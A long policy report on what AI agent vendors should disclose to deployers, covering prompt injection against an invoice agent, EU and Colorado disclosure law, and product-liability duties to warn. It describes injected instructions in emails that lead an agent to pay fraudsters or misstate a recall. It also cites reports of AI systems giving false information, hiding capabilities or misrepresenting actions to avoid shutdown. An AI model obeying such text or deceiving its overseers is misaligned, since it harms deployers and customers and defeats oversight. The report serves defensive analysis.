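# What AI Agent Vendors Should Disclose to Deployers about Capabilities and Manipulation Risks

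## Vendors, deployers and what each knows about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as email, a browser or a payment system. A chatbot mostly does harm when somebody acts on what it wrote, but an agent sends the message, changes the record or pays the bill itself. Many organisations that use agents buy them from another company, the vendor. An organisation that puts a bought agent to work among its staff or customers is called a deployer. Vendor disclosure is the information a vendor gives its deployers about what the agent can do, how it fails, how easily outsiders can manipulate it and how it may manipulate people.

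Buyers of conventional business software can learn much of what they need from a list of functions, because the software follows a path that its programmers fixed in advance. An agent's actions are less fixed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy from solution autonomy: a person sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means and may change them as new information comes in. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. A feature list or sales demonstration therefore gives a deployer little idea of how the agent will behave in its own offices, so the deployer depends on what others have learned by testing the agent and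 running it elsewhere.

### The parts of an agent and who supplies them

Suppose a firm buys an agent for its accounts department and its customer service. The agent reads supplier email and invoices, proposes payments, and answers customers' questions about orders and bills. The vendor rents the agent's underlying AI model from a developer, the company that trained it. This is the usual arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini.

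A model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns it into an agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes the harness as the layer that connects a model to its instructions, its context, its tools and a place to run. When an invoice arrives, the harness passes the text and the firm's standing instructions to the model. The model proposes a step, such as looking up the purchase order. The harness calls the accounting system and returns the result to the model. The cycle repeats until the payment proposal is ready.

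| Part | What it does in the invoice agent | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the email and chooses the next step | The developer |
| Harness | Holds instructions and memory, passes requests to tools | The vendor |
| Safeguards | Filter incoming text and check outgoing actions | Mostly the vendor, with additions from the developer and the firm |
| Tools | Give access to the mailbox, the accounts, the payment system and the customer chat | The vendor, the firm and other software companies |
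| Permissions | Fix which mailboxes the agent may read and which payments it may prepare | The firm, within the settings the vendor offers |

Real supply chains are less tidy than the table. One company can hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, a research lab that also provides models to others and runs its own chatbot. Several companies can also contribute to one agent. HubSpot, a business-software company, runs its Breeze agents only on OpenAI's models, and its customers make their own agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it.

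Responsibilities also depend on whose computers run the harness. If the firm runs it, the firm controls the credentials and the working environment, and the model provider only processes what the firm sends. If the vendor runs it, the vendor tends to become responsible for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. According to OpenAI, the firm still decides which data the agent can access, how much authority it has and when a person must approve. In mixed arrangements, a single task can move from the vendor's systems to the firm's and back.

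### What each side knows

The developer and the vendor know from testing which tasks the agent failed, which attacks got past it and under what conditions, whether or not they publish the results. They also know what changes they are planning. A new model version can alter the agent's behaviour overnight, and an update may let a connector write records that it could previously only read. They also hear about incidents elsewhere. The firm sees only one mailbox, while a vendor with a thousand customers may have seen the same fraud fail at forty of them and succeed at two.

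The firm's own knowledge is just as hard to replace. The firm knows what the agent's mailbox contains, whether an invoice for $40,000 is routine or alarming, and which staff will check the proposals and how busy they are at the end of the month. It also knows some of its customers are elderly, in debt or writing in a second language. The vendor has at best a general idea of these things, and the developer knows even less.

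The vendor stands between the model's developer and the deployer, and its own knowledge of the model can be limited. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that companies that build on a model send it inputs and receive outputs but may not see how it works inside, and that no single company may have a view of the whole chain. A vendor can therefore be candid with its deployers and still tell them very little about the model, because the developer told it very little.

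A rough sum shows why neither side can judge the risk alone. The yearly loss a firm should expect from attacks on its agent is about

attempts × share that succeed × loss per success.

Suppose 200 hostile emails reach the invoice agent in a year and one in a hundred works, so two succeed. If the agent can only queue proposed payments, and a clerk catches both, the firm loses a little of the clerk's time. If the agent can make payments of up to $50,000 without approval, the same two emails could cost $100,000. The vendor's tests help estimate the success rate. Only the firm can estimate how many attacks it attracts and what a successful one would cost. This calculation is rough, because attackers adapt and the success rate varies with the firm's settings, but neither the vendor nor the firm can call the agent safe for this firm without all three numbers.

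The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), without giving figures, that the same attack may do little against an agent with narrow permissions in a closed environment but may leak data or alter systems when the agent has wide access to files and stored passwords.

Reed and colleagues, whose "user" is the deployer here, give three reasons why knowledge about risks does not pass down the supply chain. Suppliers withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk arises from interactions between several companies' components and appears only once the agent is in use. A duty to disclose directly addresses the knowledge that suppliers withhold. It helps with unrecognised risks only to the extent that it makes suppliers look for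 them. Even an honest vendor's document will often omit interaction risks, so the deployer has to test for those.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case of interaction similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, rewrites contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The tool's maker might have known that the tool was weak, but it had no way to know how much money an attacker could reach through it.

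### Manipulation of the agent and manipulation by the agent

Manipulation of the agent means an outsider gets it to act against the interests of its deployer or user. In the example, a fraudster sends the firm an invoice containing text meant for the agent, which a human reader would not notice. The agent treats the text as an instruction and proposes a payment to the fraudster's account.

This technique is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It works because the system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from outside material. The firm's orders and the supplier's invoice both reach the model as text, and the model has to infer which carries authority. Developers train models to rank some sources above others, and vendors add filters that look for suspicious content. These defences reduce the share of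 attacks that succeed but do not reliably bring it to zero. According to Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, there is no complete technical solution at present. Sublime sells email protection and profits when customers worry about such attacks, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have the opposite interest, also treats research on defences as unfinished and advises against relying on detection alone.

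Criminals have begun to use the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to work on both human readers and AI assistants. Later the same month, Sublime Security published an account of an invoice-fraud campaign with injected instructions for email agents. Neither report gives much evidence of how often such attacks succeed. The older fraud, aimed at people, certainly operates on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) analysed a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 on a fabricated invoice. An invoice agent handles the inbox that receives such messages, and it can be manipulated by a plain lie as well as by a hidden instruction.

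An agent manipulates people when it influences them by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. Suppose a firm instructs its agent to keep refunds low, and the agent falsely tells a customer that the refund deadline passed last week. The customer is harmed even though no outsider has interfered. There is some reason to worry that agents deceive without an attacker's help. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. The agencies have in mind mainly the people who run the agent, who can at least check its logs, while a customer sees only the reply.

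Deployers have different incentives to ask about these two dangers. A firm that could lose $50,000 to a false invoice wants to know how easily outsiders can fool its agent. But a firm may prefer not to ask whether its agent manipulates customers, because an agent that talks them out of refunds saves the firm money, at least until someone complains.

### Five decisions the firm must make

The firm needs information from the vendor because it has choices to make, and there are five of them.

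1. **Whether to buy the agent.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Payments hardly fit that description. A firm that took the advice strictly would keep the agent away from invoices or not buy it at all, and a firm that goes further needs to know how the agent performed on work like its own.

2. **Which permissions to give it.** Some practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a proposal never to let one agent have all three. The invoice agent has all three. The firm could split the work, so that the agent reading supplier email can send nothing outside, but the agent answering customers would still read strangers' messages, look up accounts and reply. How far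 the firm can narrow either one depends on settings that the vendor controls.

3. **Which actions need a person's approval.** OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing subscription to document-signing software and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The payee and the amount may both be within the rules, yet a renewal commits the company to a contract. A spending limit would not catch this. Nor will an approval step if the clerk clicks through it, so the firm has to know which actions the product can hold back and what it shows the person who approves them.

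4. **What to monitor.** The firm needs a record of who started each task, which tool the agent used, where data or money went, who approved and what changed as a result. Where the vendor runs the harness, part of that record sits with the vendor. Signs that came before incidents at other customers would tell the firm what to look for.

5. **Whom to warn.** Clerks should know how the agent's proposals tend to go wrong. Customers may need to know that they are talking to an AI system, and vendors of business platforms generally leave it to the deployer to tell them. Suppliers might want to hear that an agent reads their invoices.

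A statement belongs in a disclosure only if changing it would lead the firm to make at least one of these five decisions differently. A promise of "industry-leading security" fails this test because no firm would set a permission based on it. A statement that the product cannot restrict outgoing email to approved addresses passes because it affects permissions and perhaps the purchase. The test excludes material that a regulator or researcher would want, but that seems right for a document meant for firms configuring an agent.

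### What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure most directly informs the firm's choice, but it also helps settle who is responsible for what. OpenAI's guide leaves responsibility for the outcome with the person or organisation that deployed the agent, a position that benefits OpenAI as a seller of agents. Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible in regulated industries, but would give developers and others in the chain a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Any such division needs evidence of who knew what, and a dated disclosure provides some. A firm has a poor excuse for letting an agent make payments unchecked if the vendor told it that the agent sometimes accepts altered bank details, but a much better one if the vendor knew and didn't tell it.

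Disclosure may also push vendors to improve, because a company that must state a weakness to every buyer has a reason to fix it first. This effect depends on buyers who read the statement, can compare it with a rival's and are willing to reject the product.

Disclosure cannot make an unsafe product safe. An accurate warning about prompt injection, for example, does not stop malicious emails. Deployers also cannot fix some weaknesses themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that certain risks, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are better handled once in the model than repeatedly by each company downstream. If the model in the invoice agent follows hidden instructions too readily, the developer has to make the lasting fix, but a deployer that has been warned can restrict what the agent is allowed to do or choose not to use it.

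## What the law already requires vendors to tell deployers

Disclosure duties mostly depend on the kind of decision a system makes or the size of its model, and whether the software acts as an agent makes little difference. The firm with the invoice agent therefore has to work out whether its agent does regulated work and which company in the chain owes it information. The European Union's AI Act sets out the contents of a disclosure in the most detail, and Colorado is due to apply a shorter list from 1 January 2027. Courts can also hold sellers liable for failing to warn, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends defective-product claims to software, but neither lists what a vendor must disclose.

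### Who is a provider and who is a deployer in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The vendor of the invoice agent is therefore a provider, even though it trained no model, and the firm that bought the agent is a deployer.

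The vendor is also a downstream provider because it builds on a model. Article 3(68), as reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), defines a downstream provider as any provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's. If the finished system counts as high-risk, the downstream provider is responsible for its compliance and needs technical information that only the model's developer has. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, warn that gaps in this information can leave the deployer unable to oversee the system.

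A firm that rents a model and writes its own harness for its own use is a provider too. A firm that only fills in a vendor's template usually remains a deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The third is the easiest to do by accident. If the firm told its general office agent to rank job applicants, it would take on a provider's duties, and the vendor would have to cooperate and hand over information. A sentence in the terms of sale can remove the deployer's claim to the documents, because the vendor is exempt from that obligation if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

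Adjusting the model itself rarely changes a company's legal role. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model becomes a provider of that model only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training.

### Instructions for use under Article 13

Article 13 applies to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and judging whether a person is creditworthy, and certain safety components of regulated products. The provider must supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, containing at least:

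1. the name and contact details of the provider and of any authorised representative;
2. the intended purpose;
3. the level of accuracy, including its metrics, and the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
4. known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
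5. where applicable, features that help to explain the output;
6. where appropriate, performance for the particular people or groups on whom the deployer will use the system;
7. where appropriate, specifications for input data and relevant information about the training, validation and test data;
8. where applicable, information that lets deployers interpret the output and use it properly;
9. changes to the system and its performance that the provider settled in advance, at the first conformity assessment;
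10. measures for human oversight, including technical ones that help deployers interpret the output;
11. the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including how often and which software updates;
12. where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

This list would be fairly useful to a firm configuring an agent. Item 4 bears on permissions, item 10 on approvals and item 12 on monitoring. Item 3 is weaker than it first appears, because the text expressly calls for metrics only for accuracy. A vendor could sensibly describe cybersecurity by reporting the share of injected instructions that got past its defences, but a general description of the tests could also satisfy the wording.

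Item 9 covers only planned changes, so it does not cover a new model version that the vendor did not foresee at the first assessment. If a provider has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct the system and, where applicable, inform deployers. Article 20 does not require notice of a change that makes the agent worse at reading invoices but leaves it compliant.

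Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use, so if the instructions call for human review, the deployer must by law carry it out. Either side can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The July 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act.

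The same amendments delayed Article 13. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products (previously 2 August 2027). The official reason was that the technical standards and testing bodies were not ready. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system placed on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards; systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 13 for years. Vendors change agents so often that few agents may stay exempt for long, but that depends on whether regulators count replacing the model as a substantial modification.

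One transparency duty already applies to ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The rule covers the invoice agent's customer chat, where the disclosure is useful to customers but gives the deployer no new information.

### What the model's developer owes the vendor

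Article 53(1)(b) governs the earlier link in the chain. A developer of a general-purpose model must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. It exempts free and open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The documentation must give the downstream provider a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and Annex XII fixes the minimum contents:

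- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy;
- the release date, the methods of distribution and the licence;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model;
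- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected and prepared them.

An engineer could use this information to connect a model to a harness, but it would be much less useful to someone deciding whether the agent may pay bills, because the annex does not require test results. The general requirement to convey limitations might be read to include them, but a developer can complete every listed item without reporting a failure rate. The developer may also protect trade secrets. It owes the documentation to the vendor rather than to the vendor's customers, and Article 53 does not require the vendor to pass it on.

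The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which is voluntary, turns these requirements into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks whether each item goes to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for such models), national authorities, or downstream providers. Energy use and training compute, for example, go only to the authorities. Developers that sign this part of the code promise to give downstream providers the items marked for them and to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. They also promise to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years. The right to request information is probably more useful to a vendor than the form, because the vendor can ask about the model limitations that matter for invoices.

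Fines for developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since the July amendments, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office can also fine a developer up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it stays in breach. Orrick explains that the amendments gave the Office sole supervision of systems that a provider builds on its own model. The Office would therefore supervise an invoice agent sold by the company that trained its model, while a national authority would generally supervise one from an independent vendor.

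### Colorado's act of 2026 and the act it replaced

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a "consequential decision" about education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The act's definition of "developer" includes companies that only sell or license such technology, so it covers most of the companies this report calls vendors.

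From 1 January 2027, Colorado's new AI act requires developers to give each deployer documents in a form the deployer can reasonably understand. The act replaces SB 24-205, a 2024 statute that never took effect. Three law firms have compared the two. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* and Lowenstein Sandler list what the new act drops, and Alston & Bird likens the documents it still requires to a model card, a short factual summary of a model.

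| Subject | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Foreseeable uses; known harmful or inappropriate uses | Intended uses; known harmful or inappropriate uses |
| Training data | Summaries | Categories, to the extent known |
| Limitations | Limitations and known discrimination risks | Known limitations and risks; when not to use the system |
| Testing | Documentation required | Not mentioned |
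| Data governance | Documentation required | Not mentioned |
| Newly found discrimination | Report to deployers and the attorney general within 90 days | No separate report |
| Instructions | Part of the wider documentation | Proper use, monitoring and human review |
| Help with the deployer's own notices | Documentation for the deployer's compliance | Information reasonably necessary for notices to consumers |

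The loss of testing matters most because the new act requires developers to disclose "known" limitations, and a developer that tests little will know of few. Colorado's regulators appear to have seen this problem. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose any tests they ran, with methods and results, and to state when they had run none. It also asked which information deployers are most likely to read. The department's accompanying draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), did not require developers to report test results.

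The 2026 act has stronger requirements for disclosing changes. A developer must notify every deployer, within a reasonable time, of material updates and of changes to the intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. An update is material if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to affect output or performance in a way relevant to the intended use. The definition expressly includes changes to model parameters and default settings. Public release notes suffice only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and notices for at least three years.

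Under the August draft rules, a company that builds on another's regulated technology would have to obtain the upstream developer's documents and pass them on. The draft's example is a company that integrates third-party language models into an application and sells it. This requirement would fill the gap that Article 53 leaves in Europe. But under the act, a company is not a developer if others built its component into a regulated system without its actual knowledge. The maker of a general-purpose model may therefore owe no documents for the vendor to pass on.

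Vendors can also avoid the act's documentation duties, which cover only products marketed, configured, contracted or sold for influencing consequential decisions. Software that answers consumers' questions is exempt if nobody intends or advertises it for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. Vendors that are covered have some reason to write a precise document, because in discrimination cases a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination are void, unless the developer met its disclosure duties and the customer went outside the intended use. A careful statement of intended uses therefore protects the vendor as well as informing the deployer, but it also gives vendors an incentive to define those uses narrowly.

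Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Each violation is a deceptive trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer protection law. Until 2030, a company that receives a notice of violation generally has 60 days to fix the problem, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post, so few developers can expect an inspection.

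### The unfinished rules and the court challenge

The attorney general must adopt rules on consumer notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The department filed its first draft on 11 August, circulated a revised one on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked for more time to comply around the time of the hearing. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

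In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the October draft. The draft would require deployers to name the sources of personal data behind a decision, and it presumes they know which sources their vendors used. The Chamber calls this unworkable. If the requirement survives, deployers will have a strong reason to make vendors disclose those sources by contract. Crenshaw also objects to a presumption that a system influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw its output and reached a consistent result. Under that presumption, a clerk who approves an agent's recommendation would need evidence of independent review to show that the agent did not influence the decision.

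The draft kept the January start date. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind later decisions. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day, but they regulate the business using the system, and only where the system substantially replaces human judgment.

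The court case may matter more than the rules. xAI, an AI developer, sued in April 2026 to stop the 2024 act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The resulting court order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's new request for an injunction, which was due by 11 June. On that wording, the attorney general could not act on violations from the pause even after it ended. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. Colorado's list is therefore law and has a start date, but a deployer should not count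 on the state to obtain the documents for it in early 2027.

### Laws on the largest models, and federal purchasing

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, stating the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with agreed amendments, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

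Deployers can read these publications, but they address a different danger. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a false invoice for $50,000 falls far below it. Neither law requires vendors to explain how an agent's harness and safeguards change the model's behaviour.

Federal agencies obtain documents from vendors through their contracts. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-26-04, tells agencies buying large language models to request at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for end users, and a way for users to report faulty output. The memorandum is meant to enforce the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so it focuses on biased output. If a vendor fails to comply, the agency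 can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Private buyers could write similar terms, but few have a federal agency's bargaining power. Some public buyers also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's software components, but it doesn't describe how the product behaves.

### Which duties reach the invoice agent

An agent that pays suppliers and answers questions about orders is not high-risk under Annex III, and it does not ordinarily make consequential decisions under Colorado law. This changes if the firm lets the agent decide which individual customers may pay in instalments. In the EU, judging those customers' creditworthiness would make the system high-risk. In Colorado, the August draft counts instalment plans and the transmission of funds as financial services, and the vendor would have to provide documents if it had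 sold or configured the agent for such decisions.

| Duty | Does it reach the invoice agent? | Attack success rate? | Change notice to the deployer? | Statement on manipulation of people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only if it takes on a high-risk use, from 2 December 2027 | No; tested cybersecurity, with no set metric | Planned changes in the instructions; Article 20 adds notice of non-compliance | Only as a foreseeable risk to health, safety or rights |
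| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, the customer chat | No | No | No; only that the customer is dealing with AI |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b), and the code's form | Indirectly; the developer informs the vendor | No | No; the developer updates the vendor's documentation | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Only if sold or configured for consequential decisions, from 1 January 2027 | No; known limitations and risks | Yes, within a reasonable time | Not expressly; only as a known risk |
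| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Indirectly, if a covered developer made the model | No | No; public reports on new or substantially modified models | No |
| Federal terms, M-26-04 | Only if a federal agency buys it | No | Not among the minimum items | No |

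## The duty to warn in product liability

In the United States, a company can have a duty to warn even when no statute requires it, because product liability is mostly state law made by judges case by case. A seller that fails to warn people of a danger may have to compensate those its product injures. A jury decides after the injury whether the seller should have said more, so this law affects a vendor's disclosures mainly through what its lawyers expect a jury to decide.

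The rules differ between states. Lawyers usually start from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that bind a court only once it adopts them. The relevant parts of the Restatement (Second) of Torts date from 1965, and the Restatement (Third) on product liability dates from 1998.

Two accidents with the invoice agent show the scope of these rules. In the first, a false invoice gets past the agent and the firm pays a fraudster $50,000. For the second, suppose the firm sells gas heaters and the manufacturer has recalled one model. A stranger emails the agent a fake notice containing a hidden instruction to treat the recall as over. The agent tells a customer that the recalled model is safe, and the customer lights one and suffers carbon monoxide poisoning.

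### What the injured customer must prove

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), a product is defective for lack of a warning if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The second condition is vague. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the law professors Henderson and Twerski want plaintiffs to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", much as plaintiffs in design cases propose a better design. Under their proposal, a customer harmed by a manipulated agent would have to write the warning that the vendor left out. It might say that hidden text in email had changed the agent's answers in three out of a hundred tests.

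**Knowable risks.** The seller must warn of risks that it knew or could have known when it sold the product. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court let an asbestos maker defend itself with evidence that science could not have revealed the danger at the time. Ignorance alone is not a defence, because the Restatement's commentary treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have shown. This standard is stricter than Colorado's new duty to disclose "known" limitations. Researchers and security companies have written about prompt injection for years, so a vendor of an email agent would have difficulty arguing that the risk was unknowable.

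Nobody has to warn of an obvious danger. Primerus, a network of law firms, cites a California case in which the court found the dangers of slingshots too obvious to need a warning. Some security chiefs might find prompt injection obvious, but a customer asking about a heater would not.

The Restatement's commentary directs courts to judge whether a warning is adequate by considering its content, how easy it is to understand, how forcefully it is worded and who is likely to read it. The vendor might point to a line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes. A jury could well find this inadequate, because it does not tell readers that strangers can change what the agent says about safety.

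To establish causation, the customer must also show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a chatbot and the death of a teenager, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that under Florida law, someone who never read a product's label cannot claim that the label contained too little information. The court also found no authority for requiring plaintiffs to plead that they had heeded warnings in the past.

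When a seller gave no adequate warning, the plaintiff has to prove what someone would have done if they had received one. Many courts therefore apply a heeding presumption, which assumes that the person would have followed an adequate warning unless the seller brings evidence to the contrary. The Restatement (Third)'s drafters at one point proposed that plaintiffs prove this themselves. In *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, Geistfeld objected that sellers would then have too little incentive to warn about risks they cannot remove. Prompt injection fits that description well. The presumption only determines who must produce evidence and is not a finding that people heed warnings. A vendor could rebut it by showing that the deployer had ignored three earlier notices about the same weakness.

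The vendor will also blame the stranger who sent the email, but this may not free it from liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites the Restatement (Second) for the rule that a crime does not free a company from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless.

### Dangers that the seller discovers later

Section 2(c) judges the product as it was at the time of sale. Section 10 adds a duty to warn afterwards if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

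1. the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn, and can assume they do not know of the risk;
3. it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
4. the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

A company that sold lawnmowers through shops ten years ago may not meet the second and third conditions. A vendor of agents easily meets both, because it bills every deployer and can usually put a message on the administrator's screen. Any dispute would mostly be about whether the new risk was substantial.

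Not every state goes as far as section 10 of the Restatement. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) compares the two section by section. Minnesota's leading case, *Hodder v. Goodyear* (1988), concerned wheel rims that could fly apart during servicing, and the court recognised a duty to warn after sale only in special cases. Vendors that host the agent themselves may face a stricter rule, because each new version is arguably a new product and the ordinary duty to warn would then apply from the day of release.

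### Warning through the deployer

The poisoned customer never dealt with the vendor. Several rules with overlapping names determine whether the vendor could meet its duty by warning the firm. Farkas, in *Application of the Sophisticated User Defense*, traces them all to section 388 of the Restatement (Second), which covers anyone who supplies a dangerous article for another person's use.

| Rule | Typical seller | When the seller need not warn the end user itself |
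|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary | Maker of a prescription drug | It has adequately warned the prescriber, who is in a position to reduce the risk |
| Sophisticated user | Maker of equipment for a skilled trade | Users of that kind know or should know of the danger |
| Sophisticated intermediary | Supplier of a hazardous raw material | It warned the buyer, or sold to one it knew was or should be aware of the specific danger, and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others |
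| Bulk supplier | Seller of chemicals by the tanker load | The buyer knows the danger and processes or repackages the material |
| Component supplier | Maker of a part | The part is not itself defective, and its maker took no substantial part in building it into the product |

Comment n to section 388 gives the considerations behind most of these rules, including how dangerous the product is, how reliable the intermediary is, and how hard it would be to warn users directly. The last consideration weighs against the vendor of a hosted agent, because the vendor can put a warning in the chat window, while an asbestos supplier cannot label pipe that another company makes.

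The learned intermediary rule, which lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, is the most attractive comparison for vendors. A doctor knows the patient and chooses the dose, much as a deployer knows its customers and chooses the agent's permissions. But the drug maker must still give a warning, and the doctor has a label reporting what went wrong in trials and how often. According to the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, Utah's Supreme Court has extended the rule beyond medicine. The court described a learned intermediary as either a sophisticated party or one with knowledge "equal to that of the supplier". A deployer that never saw the attack rates lacks that knowledge, so the vendor should not be able to rely on it as an intermediary. A bank whose own security team attacked the agent before the bank bought it would be closer to a real intermediary.

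*Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the leading California case on sophisticated users, involved a trained technician whose work on air conditioners exposed him to a toxic gas. The manufacturer won because technicians with his training should have known of the danger, whether or not he did. A vendor could use this defence against a firm with a security department, but not against the customer with the heater.

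The closest precedent for a vendor that says "everyone knows about prompt injection" is *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), in which the California Supreme Court considered what a supplier of raw asbestos owed a man injured by finished products. *The sophisticated intermediary defense in products liability* (Mittal, 2017) sets out the two-part test that the court adopted, which appears in the table. The supplier lost even though its buyer, Johns-Manville, knew that asbestos was dangerous in general. The evidence did not establish that Johns-Manville knew how much worse the supplier's particular type was, and a salesperson had told customers that this type was safer. A firm that has read about prompt injection is in a similar position to Johns-Manville if nobody told it that this agent obeys one hidden instruction in ten.

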